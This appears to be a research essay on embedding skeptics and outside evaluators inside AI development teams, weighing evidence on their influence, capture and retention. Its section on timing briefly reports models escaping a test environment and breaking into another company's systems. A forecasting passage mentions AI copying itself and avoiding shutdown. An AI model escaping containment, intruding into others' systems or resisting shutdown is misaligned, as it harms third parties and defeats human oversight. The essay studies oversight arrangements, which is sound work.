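# Embedding skeptics inside AI development teams: what the evidence says about influence, capture and retention

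## What it means to embed a skeptic, and how its effect could be measured

An embedded skeptic works inside the team or company that builds a project and has the job of questioning it. Some science laboratories have brought in social scientists to do this, some medical AI projects have brought in ethicists, and large technology companies employ people to look for unfair or dangerous behaviour in their own products. Most recently, in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Both companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models. The alternative to embedding is outside review, in which a regulator, consultant or academic examines the product, usually once it is nearly finished.

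Supporters of embedding skeptics think a critic on the team improves its products. Detractors suspect ethics washing, the use of ethicists' presence or ethical language to look responsible without changing conduct. Others think either can happen, depending on the terms of the job. Judging between these views requires knowing, for each case, what power the skeptic had, what changed because of it, whether the skeptic adopted the team's views, and how long they stayed.

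A hypothetical team of ten engineers is building a program that scores rental applications for landlords. In the second week, they have to choose what the program will learn to predict. The company has plenty of records of which applicants landlords accepted, but far fewer of which tenants went on to pay their rent. Predicting acceptance would be easier, but it would build past landlords' prejudices into the score. An embedded skeptic is present for that decision and can object while it is still easy to reverse. An outside reviewer gets the program two weeks before launch. He may well discover that it marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and he may say so more bluntly than the skeptic would, since he doesn't work alongside the engineers. But by then, fixing the problem means gathering new data and training the program again, and the sales department has promised customers a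 date.

### Forms and terms

Ruth could hold several different posts. As an embedded ethicist, she would be trained in ethics or social science and work as a member of the team from the start. Researchers in Munich have proposed this practice, called embedded ethics, for medical AI. On a responsible-AI team, she would be one of the company staff who look after the fairness, safety and social effects of its AI products, probably for many product teams at once. An internal red team consists of employees assigned to find failures and harmful uses of their own company's system before others do. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but belongs to an outside organisation, as staff of the nonprofit METR have begun to do at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree and who settle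 on the test in advance, so that neither side can dismiss the result afterwards. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal, regardless of their own beliefs.

The posts differ in who pays the skeptic, who can dismiss them, what they can see, and whether they can publish findings or stop a release. Contracts vary, so the entries below describe tendencies.

| Form | Who usually pays | Who can end it | Access | Power to block a release | Freedom to publish |
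|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded ethicist | A research funder or the host | The project leader or the funder | Team meetings and documents | None, as a rule | Scholarly papers, within confidentiality rules |
| Responsible-AI staff | The company | The company | Internal products and data, often by leave of the product team | Seldom; a formal review can sometimes demand changes | Only with company approval |
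| Internal red team | The company | The company | The system before release | Seldom | Only with company approval |
| Embedded evaluator | The host or the evaluator's own funders | The host can withdraw access | Close to an employee's | None, though the evaluator may be able to go to the board | Yes, subject to the host's redactions |
| Adversarial collaboration | Usually a research funder | Either side can walk out | Shared data and a test both sides accept | None | Yes, usually by prior agreement |

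Critics tend to look first at funding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators whom no AI company owns or governs, who do no other significant business with their host, and whose pay never depends on what they find. It also calls for funding that leaves evaluators confident they would survive an unflattering report. That last condition is the hardest to meet when the host pays, because a contract can forbid bonuses for favourable findings more easily than it can oblige the company to renew.

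A company can fire Ruth if she is an employee, and it can take back her pass if she is an outside evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) bases much of the case against the arrangement on Anthropic's ability to revoke whatever authority METR has over it. Inspectors with legal authority are in a stronger position. As Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, American meat plants may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so an inspector can stop production by leaving the building. None of the posts in the table carries a comparable power.

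The main publication term to check is the redaction right, a company's contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's published report. The AI Evaluator Forum letter proposes a time limit on redaction and would allow it only to protect a short list of interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator state whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. They also mention exit clauses, which would let a company withdraw before the findings are published, as one way to reassure nervous developers. Such a clause would make publication depend on the company's goodwill. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a compromise. Apollo, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months with limited access, and OpenAI has agreed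 that Apollo may explain publicly what those limits were.

Readers need that kind of context to interpret any report from inside a development team. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, lists six things an evaluator should disclose: who the auditor is, the scope of the evaluation, its methods, the resources available to the auditor, what protected the integrity of the process, and how the results were reviewed. A report of no problems is worth very little if the evaluator saw only three documents, and without these disclosures readers may not be able to tell it from a report by someone who saw everything.

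### Why embed, and how it goes wrong

Ruth's objection in the second week illustrates the argument from timing. The argument is even stronger for AI models, because a company uses its models internally long before it sells them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this with an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Outside evaluators had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, so their tests, however good, could not have caught something that happened much earlier in development.

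An insider can also gather more information by interviewing the people who run a safety system, sitting in on meetings, and comparing the written procedure with what happens in practice. Charnock and colleagues add that staff know things nobody has written down, and that an insider is better placed to notice omissions in what the company hands over. They concede that employees may censor themselves around an evaluator, or move sensitive conversations to a channel the evaluator can't see.

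Trust is supposed to solve that problem. Tigard (2025), in *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*, recalls telling developers, "We're not here to police you – we just want to help." Engineers would probably talk more freely to such a person, but a skeptic who has promised not to police them has given up some leverage before the work begins. Tigard describes well what trust is meant to achieve, but experience on early projects and the views of seminar participants are weak evidence that it works.

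Embedding a skeptic can fail in three ways, and the most common complaint is that nobody listens. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. One, an applied scientist, joined a major launch three months before the product shipped. The scientist was there to help reduce the product's harms but was told on arrival, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little weight in decisions.

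Capture happens when a checker comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of the people being checked. Even without a bribe, Ruth may after a year see the deadline the way the engineers do. Bleher and Braun (2023), in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, regard this as the constant risk of embedded ethics, because the closeness to context that is its great strength can also bias its judgments. Charnock and colleagues see a similar danger when evaluators stay a long time, and suggest that colleagues who have remained outside review the findings from time to time.

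Capture is hard to distinguish from learning. A skeptic who drops an objection may have lost their independence or may have learned that the objection was wrong. The applied scientist who heard that the findings would not matter also told Ahlawat and colleagues that product managers make the final decisions, and that they should, because a model has to be useful and affordable as well as responsible. That view could reflect capture or good sense, and we can't tell which from the interview alone. A written record of the skeptic's opinions from before the job began, and of the reasons for each later change of mind, would help.

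The last failure is that the skeptic leaves, whether by resigning, losing the post, or being cut when a budget shrinks. Several of the people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study began and some after their interviews. One said that the work of such teams could be "wiped out overnight". If Ruth leaves, the team may lose her knowledge of why it chose rent payments over landlords' decisions, and it may go back to the cheaper data in the next version of the program.

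### Five rungs

The claim that an embedded skeptic "changes outcomes" can mean at least five things. It helps to order them by how hard it is to find evidence for each.

1. What people discuss. The engineers argue about landlords' prejudices, which they would otherwise not have mentioned. Minutes and messages from before and after Ruth's arrival would be enough to establish this.
2. What they design. The team trains the program on rent payments. Here one wants dated design documents and code, and some record of the reason for the change.
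3. What the company releases. It delays the launch, drops a feature or cancels the product. Launch records can establish that much, but to credit Ruth one also needs the decision-makers' reasons and a set of comparable launches without a skeptic.
4. What harm follows. Fewer reliable tenants lose a flat they should have got. This takes data from after the launch, plus an estimate of what the abandoned design would have done to the same applicants.
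5. What the public learns. Tenants and regulators find out how the program treats people. The evidence is a published document, together with some way of knowing what the company kept out of it.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Ruth may win the argument about data without reducing harm if landlords ignore the score. The company may also publish a frank report about a product without ever having changed it.

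Most of what researchers know about embedded skeptics comes from asking the skeptics or their hosts. This is a reasonable way to learn about conversations, since a skeptic who was in the room can describe what was said, but it is a poor way to measure later effects on the product. The people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could talk at length about how they joined teams, identified problems and built measurements, but many admitted that they had little insight into what the product teams finally decided. They had far more control over measuring a problem than over getting anyone to fix it, and when a product did change, it was hard to say how much harm they had averted.

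Self-interest also distorts testimony. Ruth's budget depends on showing that she had influence, and her employer's reputation benefits from the same claim. If the company has fired her, her incentives may be the opposite. Even honest witnesses can't observe how the launch would have gone without her. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff made the most progress when they could present a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality. The company had other reasons to act in those cases, so some of the changes would probably have happened anyway. The researchers who proposed embedded ethics for medical AI acknowledged this problem, and Bleher and Braun quote them asking how to judge whether embedded ethicists "have done a good job".

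### What a trial would take

The clean way to learn what would have happened without the skeptic is to assign skeptics by lot. Suppose that a company makes an important change to 10% of its launches when no skeptic is present, and to 20% when one is. How many launches would a trial need? By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance (the "power" of the trial) of detecting a difference that is real. The number of launches in each group is then roughly

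n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)²

= 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much a yes-or-no result varies by chance in the two groups, and the divisor is the square of the difference the trial is designed to detect. The company therefore needs about 200 launches with a skeptic and 200 without.

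A trial with 196 launches per group could detect a doubling of the rate from 10% to 20%. If skeptics raised the rate only to 15%, each group would need about 680 launches. Detecting an effect on harm would take even more, about 4,700 launches per group if serious accidents fell from 1% of launches to 0.5%. Launches by the same team also resemble one another, so each adds less information than an independent launch would. With ten launches per team and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, the 196 launches needed to detect a doubling would rise to about 370.

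No company is likely to do this. Hardly any has 400 comparable launches to divide up, and a frontier lab has nowhere near that many major models. The company would have to assign skeptics at random, forcing them on teams that don't want them and withholding them from products that its own staff think dangerous. A lawyer would especially dislike the withholding, since it leaves a written record that the company chose at random to examine a harmful product less closely. Engineers who change teams would carry Ruth's habits into the comparison group. The company would also be reluctant to publish the result, which would show either that the skeptics were useless or that half the launches went out worse than they needed to.

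Skeptics go to teams that are willing to have them, which biases any comparison with teams that have none. Suppose half of a company's teams are conscientious and change 16% of their launches, while the other half are in a hurry and change 4%. If the conscientious teams all volunteer for skeptics and the others don't, teams with a skeptic will change launches four times as often as teams without one, even if the skeptics have no effect. The bias can also make skeptics look harmful. If management sends them to the riskiest products, accidents will be more common on teams that have a skeptic.

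Charnock and colleagues raise the same worry about timing, because a developer that can choose when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects a good report. Reviews on a fixed schedule, or a permanent presence, would reduce that discretion. But even a sound estimate of a skeptic's effect on willing hosts would leave the effect on unwilling hosts unknown, and they presumably need questioning most.

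A company that plans to give every team a skeptic eventually could still randomize the order and compare the early teams with those waiting for one. Without random assignment, the most persuasive cases are those where a dated objection precedes a change that the host had no other evident reason to make. Random assignment is much easier in a psychology laboratory, where groups are small, decisions are hypothetical, and the experiment ends the same day.

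## Experiments on assigned dissent, sincere dissent and adversarial collaboration

By the 1980s, management researchers were testing experimentally whether a committee plans better when someone is assigned to attack its plan. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave groups of business students a strategic problem and one of three procedures. Under consensus, the members talked until they agreed. Under devil's advocacy, some members drew up a plan and the others criticised it until they had a version everyone could accept. Under dialectical inquiry, the critics also had to produce a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups both made better recommendations than the consensus groups. But students in the consensus groups were happier and more eager to keep working together, which matters for a critic who has to stay on the team for years.

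Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison over a longer period with middle managers who were rising fast in their companies. The arguing groups did better again. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. De Dreu and Weingart's own meta-analysis covered teams with their own disagreements rather than assigned ones, and found that teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse. This is only a correlation, and failing teams probably argue more.

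A group with a devil's advocate also has to follow a procedure: state its plan, listen to criticism and revise. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, point out that this procedure might explain the better decisions even if the dissent itself contributed nothing.

### Critics who mean it

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, suspected that people discount a critic who is only playing a role. She describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an essay for the magazine Spirituality & Health. In the first, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, in steps of $75,000, and all began below $150,000. The messages they read were prewritten. Some participants saw no disagreement. Others saw one member, "person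 B", argue for a high award, either because B believed in it or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, balanced between the two sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more arguments for the position they already held. Facing a devil's advocate seems to have made them more confident that they had been right.

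The second experiment tested whether some form of devil's advocacy could work. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice of the experimenter typed the same scripted objections in each group. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led them to propose more. Even the advocate known to believe the argument had no significant effect, apparently because the experimenter had assigned the role.

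Nemeth's explanation is that people see little point in engaging with someone who is acting, because they cannot win that person over. Someone who sincerely disagrees, and persists despite some personal disadvantage, makes the others consider that they may be wrong, so they start looking for information again. This is plausible, but the experiments counted thoughts and solutions. They did not test whether a group reached the right answer, and more ideas may not lead to a better choice.

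Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, came closer to a workplace by putting 201 employees and managers from various organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option at the start, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers tested whether the groups sought mainly information that supported their preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the reason, presumably because a group that is less sure of its choice has more reason to look for evidence against it. In a review of their own experiments, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that devil's advocacy helped, though less than real disagreement.

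Both research groups rank sincere dissent above assigned dissent, but they disagree on whether assigned dissent helps at all, perhaps because their procedures differed. Nemeth's advocate typed objections while the discussion continued, whereas the advocates in the 1980s studies followed a routine that required the group to revise its plan.

Ruth, the skeptic on the rental-scoring team, is hard to place in this ranking. She resembles Nemeth's third advocate because the company pays her to object and she believes what she says. But nobody assigns her a position, and she is free to approve of a design. If she objects to every launch, the engineers can attribute her objections to her job. They have more reason to think she means it if she accepts nine launches and objects to the tenth.

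### Dissenters who are wrong

Nemeth holds that a dissenter improves other people's thinking even when mistaken. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested whether dissent also improves a group's decisions even when the dissenter is wrong, using a task with a correct answer. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good points and six bad. The experimenters divided the information so that each student saw only three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad for each rival. No student could tell from their own sheet that C was best, so the group had to pool what its members knew. In a comparison condition, every student had all the information.

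| Situation before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| Divided information, all preferred the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Divided information, members disagreed and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Divided information, members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 62% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one of the agreeing groups, the members compared preferences, found that they matched, and stopped without mentioning any facts.

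The evidence that a mistaken dissenter helps is weaker than the table suggests. The 7% is only two groups out of 28. If a third group had chosen the right pilot, the difference between 7% and 26% would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985) had a result in the opposite direction: 12% of groups with conflicting preferences chose correctly, against 24% of groups without. Having somebody who is right helps more, and the evidence for it is stronger, although the experimenters could not assign this condition entirely at random because they had to wait for students who happened to prefer C. A company choosing a skeptic should therefore give considerable weight to whether the person knows the subject.

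Dissenters also had an easier time in these experiments than they would in most companies. The pilot groups had to decide unanimously, so every member had a veto, which embedded skeptics rarely have. Members of successful groups entered a raffle for music vouchers, so everyone gained from the right answer, whereas engineers in a company may want to keep a launch date that the skeptic wants to move. The session lasted about 100 minutes, which is too short for colleagues to tire of the dissenter, for a manager to pass the dissenter over for promotion, or for the dissenter to start seeing things as the others do. Using managers instead of students, as the 2002 experiment did, doesn't solve any of these problems. The experiments provide good evidence about how people think and talk in a meeting, but almost none about capture or retention.

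### The devil's advocate of Israeli military intelligence

Evidence on devil's advocates who keep the role for decades has to come from outside the laboratory. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack in October 1973, despite warning signs, the official inquiry recommended that military intelligence keep a unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit, known as Ipcha Mistabra, still existed in 2023, but Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, report that it had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. They consider that too few to test assessments of all the threats Israel faces.

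In September 2023 the accepted view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit disputed this four times in a week, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and because the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. He sent written notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual intelligence review on the 26th, and repeated the argument the next day at a meeting attended by the head of military intelligence. Nobody seems to have acted on the warning, and Hamas attacked on 7 October.

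Much of this comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, when anyone in Israeli intelligence would have liked to have foreseen it. But he gave dates, and he said the notes had gone to a wide circle of people, any of whom could have contradicted him. As he recalled it, the warning was of a confrontation, with no date and no mention of an invasion on that scale. Judging the unit fairly would also require seeing its other warnings, because people whose job is to contradict will sometimes be right by luck, and a decision-maker who has heard many false alarms has some excuse for ignoring the next one.

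The experiments suggest that sincere dissenters should do better than assigned ones, and Israeli intelligence had several. A sergeant warned senior officers by e-mail that Hamas had rehearsed its plan of attack. "It sounds imaginary to me," a lieutenant colonel replied. Soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported people examining the fence with maps, and a commander threatened one soldier with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger devil's advocate unit would have changed anything, because the leaders were unwilling to be persuaded. As far as they know, nobody senior asked for a skeptical second look at the Gaza intelligence until the early hours of 7 October.

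The army's own investigation, as Ynetnews quotes it, found "no systematic effort to challenge" the accepted view. This is surprising because the army had a unit for that purpose, but it may be accurate. The unit could send its notes to everyone, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that readers who disagreed had to give reasons. Companies can dismiss sincere objections just as easily, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it released an update to its GPT-4o model despite some of its own testers' doubts.

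### Agreeing on the test first

Adversarial collaboration makes a critic harder to ignore, because both sides commit in advance to a test. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) ran the best-known early trial of the method. Kahneman had shown with Amos Tversky that people who read a description of Linda, an outspoken woman concerned about discrimination, tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if the question asked how many women like Linda fit each description and made clear what "and" meant.

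Kahneman and Hertwig chose Mellers as arbiter and defined exactly what they disagreed about, rather than trading critical articles. They designed experiments that both considered fair, stated their predictions beforehand, ran the experiments with Mellers's help, and published jointly, including their remaining disagreements. The mistake persisted with one of Hertwig's new wordings, as Kahneman had predicted. It also appeared under some conditions with the other wording, which both men had expected to remove it. They interpreted the results differently.

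In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Some of the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. The need to agree on an experiment can also spoil the test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes out of a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, describes how looking for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to one that is peripheral to all of them.

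Ruth and the lead engineer could use the same method by agreeing to build both versions of the program and test them on past tenants whose payment records the company has. The team would switch to the other version if the one trained on landlords' decisions turned away 5% more of the reliable payers. The engineer would then have no reason to wonder whether Ruth objects out of conviction or because it is her job.

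### Skeptics and worriers on AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. The skeptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The concerned group consisted of eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. These skeptics doubted the danger of AI, whereas a skeptic embedded in a development team usually doubts the product.

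All participants began by making a forecast. The skeptics read a set of essays on AI risk, and the two sides argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. Each had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for cruxes, defined here as questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their forecasts for 2100. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into quick forecasting questions and had participants work on four in depth. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked for 31.

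| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

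Even the fall from 25% to 20% owed little to the debate. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began. The organisers had collected forecasts before and after, along with participants' reasons. Without the reasons, the obvious conclusion would have been that the skeptics had persuaded their opponents.

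The skeptics and the concerned group did find out where they disagreed. They could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement. They also agreed that very capable AI was likely this century. But the skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often died out when humans arrived.

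The search for cruxes showed how far apart these starting points are. For example, a concerned participant at 25% might find a question with a 20% chance of being answered yes, where a yes would lower their forecast to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. At least half the participants on each side had a question about that informative. But a question that changes one person's forecast does not necessarily bring two people's forecasts closer. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group of independent evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could do such things as copy itself and avoid shutdown. A yes would worry the skeptics more, and a no would reassure the concerned participants. The organisers calculated that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5.

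One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* argued that if a long argument can't persuade smart people with a good predictive record, it is probably weak. The commenter added that believers in AI risk have more to lose by changing their minds, since they may see themselves as some of the most important people in history. Rosenberg and colleagues note, however, that most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years. The results may also depend on how participants were chosen. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group, and the organisers picked both sides because they disagreed strongly, so the results may not apply to people with milder views.

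The project also bears on capture. Many skeptics spent 80 hours with the other side's best arguments and barely changed their views, so hearing those arguments doesn't by itself win a skeptic over. If skeptics inside companies do change their minds, the cause may be something the project left out, such as salary, friendship and a shared deadline, or they may have learned something true about the product.

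Some of the forecasts can now be checked. In the institute's larger 2022 tournament, from which it recruited the skeptics, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI models reached gold-medal standard in 2025. According to The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that had happened by then. None of this shows who is right about 2100. The skeptics had relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and quick progress on benchmarks is only weak evidence against that. Most of the project's own questions will have answers in 2030.

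## Social scientists placed in science laboratories

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded two programmes in which social scientists spent months or years alongside the scientists they questioned. In the Socio-Technical Integration Research programme (STIR), doctoral students spent about three months at a time in laboratories, and the scientists mostly came to like having them. At the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a coalition of university laboratories led from Berkeley, the anthropologist Paul Rabinow worked on ethics and security for about five years. The centre replaced him as head of that work in 2010, and he resigned in 2011, calling the biologists "profoundly irresponsible".

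Both programmes were meant to improve on the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to sequence all human DNA. Its American funders reserved 3% of their budget, later 5%, for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Most of this money went to university scholars who studied topics such as genetic privacy and informed consent, while a working group advised the project. *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (Stavrianakis, 2015) reports that the designers of STIR thought these scholars were too far removed from the laboratory and became involved too late. They could point out issues but had no part in the research.

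The genome project's advisers had a separate budget but weren't independent, because their working group relied for money and staff on the agencies that ran the project. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 after complaining that officials were restricting the group's independence, and the agencies then disbanded it.

### Four boxes on a sheet of paper

Erik Fisher, who founded STIR, developed its method as a doctoral student at the University of Colorado, where he spent 33 months with an engineering laboratory. A recent law required American nanotechnology programmes to take social concerns into account, and Fisher wanted to know how a laboratory could do that. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham named the approach in *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006). Funding decisions are "upstream", and decisions about how to regulate the results are "downstream". In between,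 researchers make many small choices about materials, methods and what to try next, and Fisher hoped to influence ("modulate") those choices.

Fisher's tool was a sheet of paper divided into four boxes, which the visitor and a researcher filled in together. His standard example began when a doctoral student in Colorado remarked that a material he was using was "messy". That remark led to an *opportunity*, Fisher's term for a decision somebody has to make. The *considerations* are whatever bears on the decision. Here, the laboratory director's design specified only this material, but it was inadequate for the experiment, and its environmental effects also mattered. The *alternatives* were other materials. The *outcome*, after several weeks of discussion, was a switch to a material that was better for both the experiment and the environment. According to Stavrianakis, the switch also opened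 a new line of inquiry for the whole laboratory.

Fisher and his colleagues distinguish three stages in such a change. At first, social concerns affect the work without anyone noticing ("de facto" modulation). The researcher then notices them ("reflexive") and finally may act on them ("deliberate"). The visitor isn't supposed to supply these concerns. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) describes the strict version of the method, in which the visitor asks questions but avoids introducing values, preferences or suggestions. Nemeth's experiments found that a sincere dissenter made people think harder, but a STIR visitor who follows these rules can't openly dissent, which makes them an unusual kind of embedded skeptic.

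*STIR*, Fisher and Guston's (2012) report to the NSF, describes the full-scale programme. Ten doctoral students each studied two laboratories, for a total of 20 in ten countries. A visit normally lasts 12 weeks, with a weekly session on the four boxes and interviews at the start and end. Each student's two laboratories worked in similar fields but were nearly always in different countries or regions, so the students could compare how local pressures affected research. They couldn't use the pairing to measure what difference a visitor made, because both laboratories had one.

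Daan Schuurbiers, a Dutch philosopher, came closer to having a control group. His *What happens in the Lab* (2011) reports on visits to Delft in the Netherlands and Tempe in Arizona. He spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory with four doctoral students in molecular biology, and interviewed another four only at the beginning and the end. The article doesn't compare how the two groups changed, though a comparison would have shown little with four people in each.

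Schuurbiers called himself an "embedded ethicist", a term now common in medical AI. He spoke up more than the strict method allows, and even proposed experiments. He asked why a student was wearing gloves, whether the student's research benefited society, and what would happen if anybody could order and assemble genes as they pleased.

### What people said and what they did

The most common change was in how scientists talked about their work. "We don't really make decisions around here," a laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist. At the end of an exercise, a researcher in the same study said, "I guess this really is a decision!" Fisher and Guston report that visiting social scientists regularly heard researchers deny making decisions at the start, and heard it less often later.

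Schuurbiers divides such learning into two kinds. In first-order learning, scientists get better at what they already want to do. A student who had to explain his experiment to Schuurbiers while also preparing a presentation rechecked his figures and found a calculation error. In second-order learning, scientists examine the values and assumptions behind their work. One student argued that politicians should fund whatever research most people want. Schuurbiers asked whether he would quit his job if most Europeans rejected genetic modification. "Probably not like that," the student said, but he conceded that a good argument might lead him to a different approach.

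A conversation like that can be valuable without changing an experiment, but the two are easy to confuse. A student in Delft had to choose between a human gene and a mouse gene, either of which would have worked in the micro-organism he was engineering. He discussed only technical matters with his supervisors, but admitted to Schuurbiers that he disliked the idea of putting "a piece of human in a micro-organism". The conversation revealed a moral concern behind his choice that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but it did not change the design, because he had already decided on the mouse gene.

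Fisher made much the same complaint when Schuurbiers presented this case to the other STIR researchers in 2010. Fisher found the gene example potentially interesting but wanted to know whether anyone had kept the concern in mind or whether it had affected later work. Schuurbiers answered that his hunches about this were "highly speculative". Fisher said that proof that somebody had reflected wasn't enough to show why he should care.

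The table separates the two kinds of change in the best-documented cases.

| Laboratory and visitor | What people said or thought | What they did differently |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology, Schuurbiers | Argued over whether to follow safety rules | Several started wearing lab coats |
| Molecular biology in Delft, Schuurbiers | A student voiced unease about using a human gene | Nothing; he had already chosen the mouse gene |
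| Nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent, Paul Ellwood | A researcher considered issues that his commercial partners hadn't raised | He studied the drying cycle instead of the wash |
| Environmental engineering, Bastien Miorin | A researcher called the discussion "a waste of time" | He stopped throwing nanomaterials into the municipal waste |
| Genetics, Conley | The group discussed responsible innovation | It started a newsletter for patients |
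| A laboratory in the US, Federica Lucivero | The director accepted that two of its long-term aims might conflict | No change reported, though he suggested reconsidering the agenda |

Only the detergent study changed what a laboratory was investigating. Ellwood wanted to credit the four boxes, since the drying cycle had come up in an earlier session. But the researcher had been looking for particles that stick to plates and had found none after the wash, so he already had a good scientific reason to look elsewhere. Getting researchers to wear lab coats was a modest success, as regulations already required the coats and they protect the wearer. One member of the group wrote to Schuurbiers that he had been meaning to wear his, and that Schuurbiers's talk and seeing a colleague in a coat had persuaded him.

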